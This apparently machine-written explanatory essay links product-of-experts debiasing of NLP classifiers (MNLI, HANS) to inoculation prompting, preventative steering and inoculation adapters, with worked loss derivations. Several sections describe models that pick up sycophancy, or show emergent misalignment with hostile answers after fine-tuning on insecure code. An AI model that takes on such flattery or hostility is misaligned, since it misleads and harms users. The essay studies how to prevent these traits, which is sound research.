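# Absorbing shortcuts during training: product-of-experts debiasing as a precedent for inoculation prompting and preventative steering

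## Shortcuts in training data and training aids that are later removed

A *shortcut* is a pattern that predicts the right answer in a model's training data but not in general. Neural networks readily learn shortcuts because training rewards a right answer however the network reaches it. In 2019, researchers working on language classifiers began to counter shortcuts with product-of-experts debiasing. They trained a deliberately biased *auxiliary model* to capture the shortcut, ran it beside the *main model* during training to reduce the training pressure on the main model to learn the same thing, and then discarded the auxiliary model. Two methods from 2025, inoculation prompting and preventative steering, also use a training aid that is later removed, but they apply to chat models and target *traits*. These are general behavioural tendencies, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want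 to hear), that a model can acquire from its training examples along with the skill its developers wanted.

### Passing a test for the wrong reason

Waterbirds, a standard image benchmark used in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), is a simple example of a shortcut. In its training pictures, the type of background correlates with the type of bird. A network that classifies by background alone scores well on similar pictures but fails when the correlation changes.

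Much of the debiasing research used text, especially *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" implies "A man is making music" (entailment), contradicts "The stage is empty" (contradiction), and leaves open whether "The man is famous" is true (neutral). The Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference dataset (MNLI) contains several hundred thousand such pairs from sources like fiction, government reports and telephone calls.

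Crowd workers wrote the second sentence of each MNLI pair to fit a requested label. People who have to contradict a sentence quickly often use a negation, so words like "never" and "nobody" appear more often in contradictions than in other examples. Gururangan and colleagues documented such patterns in 2018. A classifier that sees only the second sentence can therefore beat chance, even though the correct label depends on how the two sentences relate.

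A second clue is word overlap. When the second sentence reuses the words of the first, the answer in MNLI is usually entailment. McCoy and colleagues built the HANS test set in 2019 to expose models that rely on this clue. In every HANS pair, the second sentence reuses the words of the first, but in half of the pairs the first sentence does not imply the second. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge". Such a pair is a *counterexample*, an example on which following the shortcut gives the wrong answer. MNLI contains few counterexamples to the overlap clue, so relying on it does a model little harm in training. For a model trained on MNLI, new MNLI pairs are *in-distribution* test data because they are drawn the same way as the training data, while HANS is *out-of-distribution* because the training patterns no longer hold there.

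Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, found the same problem in tasks other than natural language inference. One of their datasets consists of questions about images, split so that "tennis" is the most common answer to "What sport..." questions in training and "skiing" is the most common in testing. A model that answers from the wording of the question alone does badly on the test questions.

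It is easy to do well on HANS by adding HANS-like sentences to the training data, as Clark and colleagues concede, so a good score is informative only when the method had no access to such examples. Removing word overlap as a feature altogether would not solve the problem, because overlap is real evidence about meaning and a model that ignored it would be bad at inference.

### What happens when a model trains

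A classifier produces one raw score, called a *logit*, for each possible answer. The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for entailment, neutral and contradiction become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged.

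The *cross-entropy loss* measures how badly the model did on an example. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so the loss is 0.41 if the right answer is entailment and 2.41 if it is contradiction. The *gradient* describes how the loss would change with a small change to each of the model's adjustable numbers, its *weights*. Training computes the gradient and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

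The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target. When entailment is the right answer, the gradient is −0.33 for entailment and +0.24 and +0.09 for the other two labels. If the model had already given entailment a probability of 0.99, the gradient for entailment would be −0.01. An example that the model already predicts confidently and correctly therefore hardly changes the weights, and both debiasing and the 2025 methods rely on this.

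A language model works the same way, except that its possible answers are all the *tokens* (words or pieces of words) that could come next, and the loss adds up over the tokens of the training response. *Fine-tuning* means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Many researchers do it with a *LoRA adapter* (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the model uses W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices whose shared dimension is the adapter's *rank*. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-32 adapter for it has 262,144, under 2% as many. Because the correction is stored separately from W, researchers can attach, freeze or remove it.

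*Activations* are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input, so unlike weights, they change from one input to the next. In a language model, each token has a long vector of activations, called the *residual stream*, which every layer adds to. *Steering* means adding another vector to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour.

### Traits that come along with the lesson

Fine-tuning data for a chat model can show a wanted behaviour and an unwanted one in the same response. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) uses a small arithmetic dataset of this kind. In every example, a user proposes the correct answer to a greatest-common-divisor problem, and the assistant praises the user, confirms the answer and works through the steps. A model trained on this data can learn to do the arithmetic, but it can also learn to agree with users.

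"The user is right" is a shortcut because it holds throughout the training data and fails outside it. Training on that data leaves the model with a trait, a readiness to agree that also shows up on other tasks. Other datasets have no misleading cue in the input. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in their own *Inoculation Prompting* paper, trained models on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and entirely in capitals, aiming to teach one habit without the other. MNLI has at least a few counterexamples to word overlap, but the capitalised Spanish answers include no counterexamples to either habit, so nothing in the data marks one as unwanted.

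Training can also affect a model's behavior in contexts unlike the training data. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code became hostile or harmful on questions unrelated to code. They named this *emergent misalignment*. Other groups produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for dangerous sports. Tan and colleagues even produced some with answers expressing odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, whereas answers expressing popular tastes had no such effect. Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment by asking the model a fixed set of questions. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), for instance, Riché, Tan and colleagues sample ten answers to each of 48 questions from Betley's team, have a second model score them from 0 to 100, and count an answer as misaligned if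 it scores above 50 for coherence and above 70 for harmfulness.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, treat emergent misalignment as a case of shortcut learning. They write the model's response to a prompt x as an average over personas p that it might adopt:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\, P(p \mid x)$$

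Every insecure-code example looks like the work of a malicious author. On this account, fine-tuning makes the model more likely to adopt that persona on every prompt, including prompts about history or personal advice. The main evidence is a control from Betley's team, in which fine-tuning on the same insecure code does not cause broad misalignment when the requests give an educational reason for wanting it.

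They also tested the idea by fine-tuning a model once, finding the dominant direction of the change in its weights, discarding that model, and fine-tuning again while blocking updates along that direction. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, this removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the gain on the task. In a much smaller chat model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, misalignment fell about fivefold. Their theorems assume that each example's gradient splits neatly into a persona part and a task part. The experimental results are roughly what one would expect if that assumption held, but they don't establish it.

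### Add a term, train, remove the term

To debias a model, Clark and colleagues first train a "bias-only" model that can use only the shortcut. For HANS, it sees features of the shared words, and for image questions, it sees only the type of question. They then fix this model and train the main model so that their combined predictions are correct. The simplest combination is a *product of experts*, which multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. Where the shortcut already gives the right answer, the main model gains little by learning it too. At test time, the main model runs alone. He and colleagues proposed the same product in the same year. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) also uses this method, and identifies the extra computation for the bias model as its main drawback.

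The chat-model methods began in July 2025, when Chen, Arditi and colleagues published preventative steering. It uses a *persona vector*, the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait and when it shows the opposite. In a typical set-up, described in *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), researchers add the frozen vector to the residual stream after one layer while LoRA adapters train, then remove it. In October 2025, Tan's group and Wichers's group released papers on inoculation prompting on the same day. Both groups add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You always speak in Spanish", to the training prompts and leave it out at deployment. Riché and colleagues introduced inoculation adapters in 2026. They train a LoRA adapter on the unwanted trait alone, attach it frozen while a second adapter learns the task, and keep only the second.

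| Method | What researchers add | Where it acts | What they keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product-of-experts debiasing (2019) | A biased model's predictions | Output probabilities | The main model |
| Preventative steering (2025) | A trait-inducing vector | Activations | The fine-tuned weights |
| Inoculation prompting (2025) | A request for the trait | Input text | The fine-tuned weights |
| Inoculation adapters (2026) | A frozen adapter that carries the trait | Weights | The task adapter |

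In each row, an *absorbing term* accounts for the unwanted pattern during training, so the weights kept afterward are under little pressure to learn it. This effect is called *absorption*. Some methods have an adjustable strength. For example, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that steering at strength zero is ordinary fine-tuning. All four methods require someone to know in advance what to absorb, such as a clue in MNLI or a trait that a prompt can name.

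The rows differ in how stable the absorbing term is while the main model trains. A bias-only model has its own weights and is combined with the main model only at the output, so training the main model cannot alter it. A prompt is text that the main model processes with its trainable weights, so training can change how the model responds to it. The model may end up showing the trait only when something like the prompt is present, which is known as *conditionalisation*.

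### Who connected the two literatures

Tan and colleagues, who were among the inventors of inoculation prompting, suggest that their results may be related to a different precedent, *gradient routing*. This 2024 technique from Cloud and colleagues masks gradients so that a chosen part of a network learns a chosen behaviour. Tan and colleagues note that with gradient routing, traits get "absorbed" into specific areas of the network. In the discussion under the two groups' joint post, *Inoculation prompting*, a member of their team speculated that gradient routing moves a trait into particular parameters while an inoculation prompt moves it into a context, a point he credited to Geoffrey Irving. The post itself describes preventative steering as a steering-based variant of inoculation prompting.

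A more mathematical connection comes from Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They begin with a known result about training on a reward r, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model π₀: the best model is π₀ with each response reweighted by exp(r/β). They then treat the reward as a bundle of classifiers c₁, c₂ and so on, each of which scores one concept, such as helpfulness or flattery. For a response y to a given prompt, the best model's probability is then:

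$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y) \propto \pi_0(y) \times c_1(y)^{1/\beta} \times c_2(y)^{1/\beta} \times \cdots$$

If flattery is an unwanted factor, the starting model can be steered or prompted until it already favours flattering responses. That factor then cancels, so training no longer pushes the model towards flattery. Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" and group steering, inoculation prompting, reward shaping and data filtering under that term.

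This is close to the debiasing argument and has the same weak point, an assumption of independence. The formula requires the rewarded behaviours to be statistically independent, and Clark and colleagues' justification for multiplying predictions requires the shortcut to be independent of the rest of the input once the label is known. Bhalla's derivation applies less closely to inoculation prompting as originally tested, because it concerns reward and those experiments trained on fixed example responses. The factor also cancels only if the prompt raises the probability of flattery by about the right amount.

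Gilligan-Lee and colleagues link the two problems by calling emergent misalignment shortcut learning, and they cite a 2020 survey by Geirhos and colleagues that popularized the term. Riché and colleagues come closest to the older remedies. They cite work by Lee, Teney and their co-authors on training several models to differ from one another, so that they don't all settle on the simplest pattern. They also cite Liu and colleagues' *Just Train Twice* (2021), in which a second training run gives extra weight to the examples that a first model got wrong. This is similar to a baseline in Clark and colleagues' paper that weights each example by how badly the bias-only model does on it.

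The related-work sections of all three inoculation papers (Tan's, Wichers's and Riché's) leave out product-of-experts debiasing itself. Its comparison with the 2025 methods is mostly an analogy, and the developers of those methods did not make it.

Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation prompting on a shortcut in training data. They filtered restaurant reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had high sentiment scores and all others had low ones, then reversed the pattern in the test data. Training with an instruction that stated the false pattern recovered most of the accuracy that the model would otherwise have lost. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning, unrelated instructions and a method that adds a cautionary instruction only at test time. They did not train a biased auxiliary model on the same reviews, as product-of-experts debiasing does, so we can't tell from this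 experiment whether that or inoculation prompting removes more of the shortcut.

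## How multiplying two models' predictions weakens the pull of a shortcut

Product-of-experts debiasing leaves the dataset, the labels and the main model's architecture alone. It changes only the prediction that goes into the loss. In the two-stage version that Clark and colleagues use, training runs as follows:

1. Train the auxiliary model with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, on features that carry the shortcut, such as the share of words that the two sentences of an MNLI pair have in common.
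2. Freeze the auxiliary model's weights.
3. For each training example, compute the auxiliary's probability $b_j$ and the main model's probability $m_j$ for every label $j$.
4. Add $\log b_j$ to $\log m_j$ and apply the softmax, which gives a combined probability $\hat p_j$.
5. Compute the cross-entropy loss of the combined prediction against the true label.
6. Update the main model's weights, and no others, to lower that loss.
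7. After training, discard the auxiliary and use the main model alone.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying, so step 4 amounts to:

$$\hat p_j = \mathrm{softmax}(\log m_j + \log b_j) = \frac{m_j\, b_j}{\sum_k m_k\, b_k}$$

The classifier in the previous section's example gave entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose an auxiliary model gives them 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 because of heavy word overlap. The combined prediction is then about 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. If entailment is the right answer, the loss falls from 0.41 to 0.03 before the main model has changed at all, so changing the main model can reduce the loss only slightly further.

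The rule comes from Hinton (2002), *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, which used it to model complicated data, such as images of handwritten digits, by multiplying many simple models. One expert might enforce the overall shape of a digit while others enforce the fine structure of strokes in small patches. Unlike an average, a product can be much sharper than any of its members, because each expert can rule out possibilities that the others allow. Hinton trained and kept all the experts, whereas debiasing freezes one and later discards it. Debiasing also avoids the main difficulty in Hinton's paper. The normalising sum in his products runs over every possible image, so he had to approximate its gradient, but for a classifier with three labels the sum has only three terms.

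### Why a product and not some other combination

Clark and colleagues justify multiplication with a short derivation that splits an input $x$ into the shortcut features $x^b$ and everything else, $x^{-b}$. The label is $c$, and ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every label". Rescaling removes that factor.

$$
\begin{aligned}
p(c \mid x) &= p(c \mid x^{b}, x^{-b}) \\
&\propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\; p(x^{b} \mid c, x^{-b}) \\
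&= p(c \mid x^{-b})\; p(x^{b} \mid c) \\
&= p(c \mid x^{-b})\; \frac{p(c \mid x^{b})\; p(x^{b})}{p(c)} \\
&\propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\; \frac{p(c \mid x^{b})}{p(c)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line splits the input into its two parts. The second applies Bayes' rule, treating the non-shortcut evidence as already known and the shortcut as new evidence. The third assumes that, once the label is known, the rest of the input gives no further information about the shortcut, so $x^{-b}$ drops out of the second factor. The fourth applies Bayes' rule again to turn the probability of the shortcut given the label into the probability of the label given the shortcut. The last drops $p(x^b)$, which does not depend on the label.

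Suppose two labels are equally common, and word overlap alone makes entailment 90% likely, while everything else about a pair makes it 40% likely. The products are 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for entailment and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for non-entailment, so the whole input makes entailment 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 86% likely, and entailment is the better guess on new MNLI pairs. On data where overlap doesn't predict the label, non-entailment is the better guess because only the 40% estimate applies.

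Debiasing uses this formula in reverse. Researchers want a model of $p(c \mid x^{-b})$, but they usually cannot remove the shortcut from the input. They can estimate $p(c \mid x^b)$ with the auxiliary, and ordinary training pushes the combined prediction toward $p(c \mid x)$, so the main model has to supply the missing factor. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, write the best possible main model as $p(c \mid x)$ divided by the auxiliary's prediction and rescaled. In the example, dividing 0.86 by 0.9 and 0.14 by 0.1, then rescaling, gives back the 40% and 60%.

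That factor is useful because it should still hold when the dataset changes. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, assume that the shortcut's relation to the label changes between training and test, but the remaining evidence's relation to the label does not.

Clark and colleagues leave out the division by $p(c)$, the overall frequency of each label. This makes no difference in MNLI, where the three labels are equally common. In their image-question data, some answers are much more common than others, and omitting the term means the main model also loses its preference for common answers. They wanted that effect, but it would be a drawback on a dataset where label frequencies stay the same at test time.

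### When the independence assumption fails

Clark and colleagues say that independence "will often be too strong" an assumption, and built a dataset that violates it. They added a token to the start of the second sentence of each MNLI pair. In 80% of examples, the token matched the correct label nine times out of ten, and the sentence ended with a "0" to mark the token as reliable. In the other 20%, the token was random and the sentence ended with a "1". The auxiliary model received only the first token, while the main model received the whole sentence.

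The token is right about 79% of the time overall, so an auxiliary would learn roughly that level of confidence. This is too low for the reliable group and far too high for the random one. The main model could tell the groups apart by the end marker, and it learned to subtract the auxiliary's contribution where the auxiliary was unreliable. On examples marked "1", it gave the label indicated by the token an average probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased model would have given it 33%. It kept making this correction at test time, when there was no auxiliary to correct for.

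Real datasets have no end markers, but something similar could easily happen. Word overlap might be a better clue in short sentences than in long ones, and an auxiliary that doesn't account for length would then err in opposite directions on short and long sentences.

### The gradient on the main model

Let $z_j$ be the main model's logit for label $j$ and $y$ the correct label. The loss on one example is:

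$$L = -(z_y + \log b_y) + \log \sum_k \exp(z_k + \log b_k)$$

To find how the loss changes with $z_j$, differentiate the two terms separately. The first contributes −1 if $j$ is the correct label and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the second is the softmax of the sums, which is the combined probability $\hat p_j$. The auxiliary's numbers are constants because it is frozen. So, with $t_j$ equal to 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others:

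$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = \hat p_j - t_j$$

This is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient with the combined prediction in place of the main model's own. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) describes its two extremes. If the auxiliary model gives the correct label a probability close to 1, the combined probability is also close to 1 for any moderate logits, and the gradient is close to zero for every label, so the main model learns almost nothing from that example. If the auxiliary model gives every label the same probability, it cancels out of the product, and the main model trains as though it were alone.

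In the third case, the auxiliary is confident and wrong, and the gradient is larger than in ordinary training. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) shows this for two labels, where each model has a single logit and the gradient depends only on the sum of the two logits. Suppose the main model's logit is 5, so that it gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%. Ordinary training would barely change it. If the auxiliary's logit is −5, the sum is zero, the combined probability is 50%, and the main model's gradient is as large as if it had been guessing.

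*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* describes the method as down-weighting examples according to the auxiliary's confidence. That is true of examples that fit the shortcut, but it omits the stronger effect that counterexamples have on training. Canceling the pull of a shortcut requires both effects.

### Ten examples worked through

Suppose ten training examples contain the same cue and no other useful evidence. Nine are labeled A and one is labeled B. The main model starts by giving each label a probability of 50%. The pull toward A is how strongly the gradient pushes the main model's logit for A upward, averaged over the ten examples.

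Without an auxiliary model, each of the nine A examples pushes toward A with a force of 0.5, and the one B example pushes back with 0.5, so the average push toward A is (9 × 0.5 − 0.5)/10 = 0.40. With an auxiliary that gives A a probability of 0.9, each A example pushes with only 0.1, and the B example pushes back with 0.9, so the average is (9 × 0.1 − 0.9)/10 = 0.

| Auxiliary's probability for A | Pull toward A at the start | Loss at the start | Main model's final probability for A |
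|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | −0.09 | 0.47 | 0.08 |

The last column follows from where training settles. The average gradient is zero only when the combined probability for A is 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying probabilities multiplies odds, so the main model's odds are 9 divided by the auxiliary's. If the auxiliary gives A a probability of 0.7, its odds are 2.33, so the main model's odds are 3.86, or a probability of 0.79. If the auxiliary gives A 0.99, its odds are 99, so the main model's odds are 1 to 11, or a probability of 0.08.

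An auxiliary that is too weak leaves part of the shortcut in the main model, which could be called under-absorption. One that is too strong causes over-absorption, where the main model learns the shortcut backwards. With the auxiliary at 0.99, the main model learns to treat the cue as strong evidence for B. The initial pull is small, so a short training run might stop well before 0.08, but the pull is in the wrong direction from the start. The cancellation in Bhalla and colleagues' formula can also be too weak or too strong.

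The problem can be noticed from the starting loss. Because the main model starts at 50/50, this is the auxiliary's own loss on these examples. It is lowest at 0.9, where the pull is zero, because the loss depends only on the sum of the two logits and its slope is zero at its minimum. The loss at the end of training doesn't help, because it is 0.33 in all four rows. A main model that ignores the cue and one that has learned its reverse fit the training data equally well once their auxiliaries are attached.

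If all ten examples carry the label A, the pull is instead 1 minus the auxiliary's probability, so 0.1 for an auxiliary at 0.9 and 0.01 for one at 0.99. It never reaches zero or turns negative, so over-absorption can't happen. But without counterexamples, the main model would still learn the shortcut given enough steps, and a stronger auxiliary would only slow it down. Sanh and colleagues saw signs of this when they added a prefix that revealed the label to 20,000 MNLI examples. When the prefix was right nearly every time, debiasing stopped working well because hardly any counterexamples remained. The capitalised Spanish answers that Tan and colleagues used also lack counterexamples, so a debiasing account of that experiment would have to rest on slowing the learning down, not on balancing it.

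### The auxiliary has to be calibrated

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that labels it gives a probability of 0.9 are correct nine times out of ten. In the ten-example case, only the calibrated auxiliary exactly cancels the pull. Xiong and colleagues prove two theorems along these lines for two labels.

Once the auxiliary's calibration error passes a certain threshold, further error makes the debiased model less accurate on data without the shortcut, because it agrees less often with the answer that the non-shortcut evidence supports. The threshold exists because strong evidence can withstand some error. If the rest of a sentence pair makes B 99% likely, a slightly overconfident auxiliary won't change the main model's top answer. The threshold is lower when labels are inherently uncertain, as in natural language inference, where people often disagree.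 Xiong and colleagues suggest that this may explain why calibration gave inconsistent gains in their image classification experiments.

The other theorem concerns in-distribution accuracy. The main model's top answer differs from the best guess on the training distribution exactly when the auxiliary gives that guess a higher probability than the whole input justifies. In the ten-example case, this happens when the auxiliary's probability exceeds 0.9. But it can also happen with a perfectly calibrated auxiliary. In the earlier sentence pair, overlap alone made entailment 90% likely and the whole input made it 86% likely, so the debiased model answers non-entailment. Ignoring a clue that works on familiar data therefore loses some accuracy there.

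Xiong and colleagues found that existing auxiliaries were poorly calibrated, and tested two standard calibration methods. *Temperature scaling* divides all of a model's logits by one number fitted to the data. Dividing by about 2.1 would bring the overconfident auxiliary in the example from 0.99 down to 0.9. *Dirichlet calibration* is more flexible and fits a linear transformation of the log-probabilities. For the auxiliary based on word overlap, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 9.8 to 7.7, and Dirichlet calibration reduced it to 4.5. The debiased model's accuracy on HANS rose by one to three points, which is within the spread between training runs.

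The side effects of calibration are more convincing evidence because they went in the predicted direction. The word-overlap auxiliary had been overconfident, and calibrating it improved the main model's accuracy on ordinary MNLI. An auxiliary that saw only the second sentence had been underconfident, and calibrating it slightly reduced that accuracy in most versions.

Calibrating the auxiliary on average doesn't fix a failure of independence. In Clark's two-group dataset, the auxiliary would be perfectly calibrated at 79%, since the token is right 79% of the time overall, but that figure would still be wrong for both groups. Xiong's proofs assume independence, so they don't cover this case.

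### Variants and what they repair

Several other methods use the same frozen auxiliary differently. The table applies their loss formulas to the ten-example case, with an auxiliary that gives A a probability of 0.9. The figures are calculated, not measured in experiments, and show where training would settle if the cue were the only evidence.

| Method | What it does with the auxiliary | Main model's final probability for A |
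|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | Multiplies the two predictions | 0.50 |
| Removing easy examples | Deletes examples the auxiliary gets right | Falls toward 0 |
| Example reweighting | Multiplies each example's loss by $1 - b_y$ | 0.50 |
| Debiased focal loss | Multiplies each example's loss by $(1 - b_y)^2$ | 0.10 |
| Learned-mixin | Raises the auxiliary's prediction to a learned power $g$ | 0.90 if $g = 0$, 0.50 if $g = 1$, 0.10 if $g = 2$ |
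| Confidence regularisation | Softens a teacher model's predictions and trains on those | 0.59 |

**Residual fitting.** He and colleagues add the frozen auxiliary's logits to the main model's, where Clark and colleagues add log-probabilities. Within one example the two differ by a constant, which the softmax ignores, so the loss is the same. What the residual view adds is an explanation of the loss, which splits into two terms that depend on the main model:

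$$L = -\log m_y + \log \sum_k m_k\, b_k + \text{constant}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is a penalty that grows when the main model and the auxiliary put their probability on the same labels, whether or not those labels are correct. In the ten-example case, the sum in the penalty is 0.82 if the main model gives A 0.9, and 0.50 if it stays at 50/50. Moving to 0.9 fits the nine A examples better, but the penalty rises by more than the ordinary loss falls.

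He and colleagues also tried deleting every example that the auxiliary gets right. In the ten-example case, that leaves only the B example, from which the model learns the reverse of the shortcut. On real data, it greatly reduced in-distribution accuracy. Clark and colleagues used the gentler method in the table, which weights each example by 1 minus the auxiliary's probability for the correct label. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Win-win Deal*, call that probability an example's "bias degree", and several of these methods use it.

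With two labels, reweighting converges to the same point as the product of experts, but with three or more it can fail. Clark and colleagues showed this with a token that matched the correct label only 3% of the time, so it mostly ruled one label out. The auxiliary then gave the correct answer a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal and reweighting barely changed training. The product handles this case because it uses the auxiliary's probability for every label, including the one the token rules out.

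**Debiased focal loss.** Mahabadi and colleagues raise the weight to a power γ:

$$L = -(1 - b_y)^{\gamma} \log m_y$$

When γ is 0 this is ordinary training, and when γ is 1 it is Clark's reweighting. They used γ = 2 throughout without tuning it. Changing γ is a simple way to adjust the strength of the correction, but γ = 2 over-corrects in the ten-example case. Each A example gets a weight of 0.01 and the B example gets 0.81, so the single counterexample outweighs the other nine combined by nine to one. With γ = 2, the main model would end up at 50/50 if the auxiliary gave A a probability of 0.75. The right γ therefore depends on how confident the auxiliary is, and a value that works for a weak auxiliary may be too strong for a better one.

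**Learned-mixin.** Clark and colleagues designed this variant for cases where the auxiliary is reliable on some examples and unreliable on others. The combined prediction is:

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log m + g(x) \log b\big)$$

$g(x)$ is a non-negative number that the main model computes from its last hidden layer. A value of 1 gives the plain product, and 0 switches the auxiliary off. On the two-group dataset, the model learned a value of almost exactly 0 when the token was random and about 1.9 when it was reliable. A value above 1 makes sense for the reliable token, because the auxiliary gives only 79% probability to a label that is correct 90% of the time. The main model no longer had to compensate, and its average probability for the label indicated by the random token was 34.5%, close to the unbiased 33%.

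The added freedom is a problem because the main model can set $g$ to zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. In the ten-example case, the loss is the same whether the main model is at 0.5 with the auxiliary switched on or at 0.9 with it switched off, since the combined probability is 0.9 either way. Clark and colleagues saw this happen on a reading-comprehension dataset with misleading sentences added to the passages, where the average $g$ was only 0.13.

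Their repair is to add a penalty on the entropy of the auxiliary's part of the prediction:

$$R = w\, H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(g(x) \log b)\big)$$

Entropy, $H$, is high when probabilities are evenly spread, as they are when $g$ is zero. With the penalty, the average $g$ on the reading-comprehension data rose to 5.16. But the penalty keeps falling as $g$ grows, and in the ten-example case nothing else in the loss limits $g$, since the main model can always adjust to keep the combined prediction at 0.9. Too large a penalty weight $w$ would therefore lead to over-absorption. Clark and colleagues chose $w$ separately for each task, with values from 0.005 to 2. They had to tune it on the test set because they had no other data with a similar shift, which they acknowledge is an important caveat. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, had no data for tuning $w$ and kept the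 default value.

Confidence regularisation, Utama and colleagues' own method, addresses a drawback that all the down-weighting methods share. When the auxiliary model already solves an example, the main model gets little training signal from it, even about the parts unrelated to the shortcut. Clark and colleagues had noted that this effectively shrinks the training set, and that a better method would force the model to solve such examples without the shortcut. Utama and colleagues found that most of a product-trained model's drop in in-distribution accuracy came from these examples. Putting the auxiliary back at test time recovered the lost accuracy but also brought back the original failures on HANS.

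Their alternative keeps every example at full weight and changes its target. They first train a teacher model in the ordinary way, with the same architecture as the main model. They then soften the teacher's probabilities $q_j$ according to the auxiliary's probability for the correct label, $b_y$, and train the main model to match the result:

$$s_j = \frac{q_j^{\,1 - b_y}}{\sum_k q_k^{\,1 - b_y}}$$

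The target equals the teacher's prediction when the auxiliary gives the correct label zero probability, and it is uniform over all labels when the auxiliary gives the correct label probability 1. In the ten-example case, a teacher that gives A a probability of 0.9 produces targets for A of 0.55 on each A example and 0.88 on the B example, an average of 0.59. The target on the B example favours A because it comes from the teacher, which has seen only the cue. On a real counterexample, the teacher may have picked up enough other evidence to favour B.

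The formula can flatten the teacher's probabilities but never reverse its ranking of the labels, so unlike the product it can't teach the main model the opposite of the teacher's predictions. It also needs no tuning. Its weakness is that it can leave too many targets with little information about the correct label. In the Quora Question Pairs dataset, where the task is to spot duplicate questions, the overlap auxiliary solved almost 80% of the training examples, and on 53% of them it was right with a confidence above 0.8, compared with 12% on MNLI. Most of the softened targets for the Quora data were therefore close to uniform, and the main model lost some accuracy on ordinary question pairs.

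Sanh and colleagues address the same drawback by adding the ordinary loss to the product-of-experts loss. In the ten-example case, with equal weights on the two, the main model would settle at 0.82 for A, much closer to the full shortcut than to 50/50, because the product-of-experts loss resists the cue less as the combined prediction approaches certainty, while the ordinary loss still rewards learning it. *Guide the Learner* (2023) similarly argues that relying on the auxiliary's output alone can spoil helpful examples. Its remedy also compares how much each word contributed to the two models' predictions.

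To handle several shortcuts at once, Mahabadi and colleagues multiply the main model's predictions by those of more than one auxiliary. They train the auxiliaries alongside the main model, but block the auxiliaries' own loss from changing any weights the models share. Multiplication works if each auxiliary captures a different shortcut. If two of them respond to the same cue, the product counts it twice. Two auxiliaries that each give A a probability of 0.9 have combined odds of 81 to 1, and the main model in the ten-example case would end up giving A a probability of 0.10. For debiased focal loss, Mahabadi and colleagues average the auxiliaries' predictions instead, which would keep the probability at 0.9. Hinton noted in 2002 that separately trained experts need a similar adjustment, with their probabilities raised to a fractional power before they are multiplied.

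## Making an auxiliary model that captures the shortcut and little else

Researchers have to build the auxiliary model before they can use the loss formulas. If they know the shortcut, they can hide the rest of the input from the auxiliary. Otherwise, they can use a small model or cut training short, so that the auxiliary learns little beyond shortcuts. The text experiments below used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and smaller relatives of it. The usual version, BERT-base, has 110 million parameters, far fewer than the models behind today's chatbots.

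### Hiding the task from the auxiliary

For MNLI, Mahabadi and colleagues use an auxiliary that reads only the second sentence, so it has to rely mostly on clues like negation words. For FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which the model must decide whether Wikipedia evidence supports a claim, their auxiliary reads only the claim. Clark and colleagues' auxiliary for questions about images similarly gets only the question type.

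Word overlap depends on both sentences, so it needs a different restriction. The auxiliary gets a short list of computed features instead of the text. Mahabadi and colleagues check whether all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, whether they appear there as one unbroken phrase, whether they form a complete branch of the first sentence's grammatical tree, and what share of the words the sentences have in common. They also include measures of how similar BERT's representations of the two sentences are.

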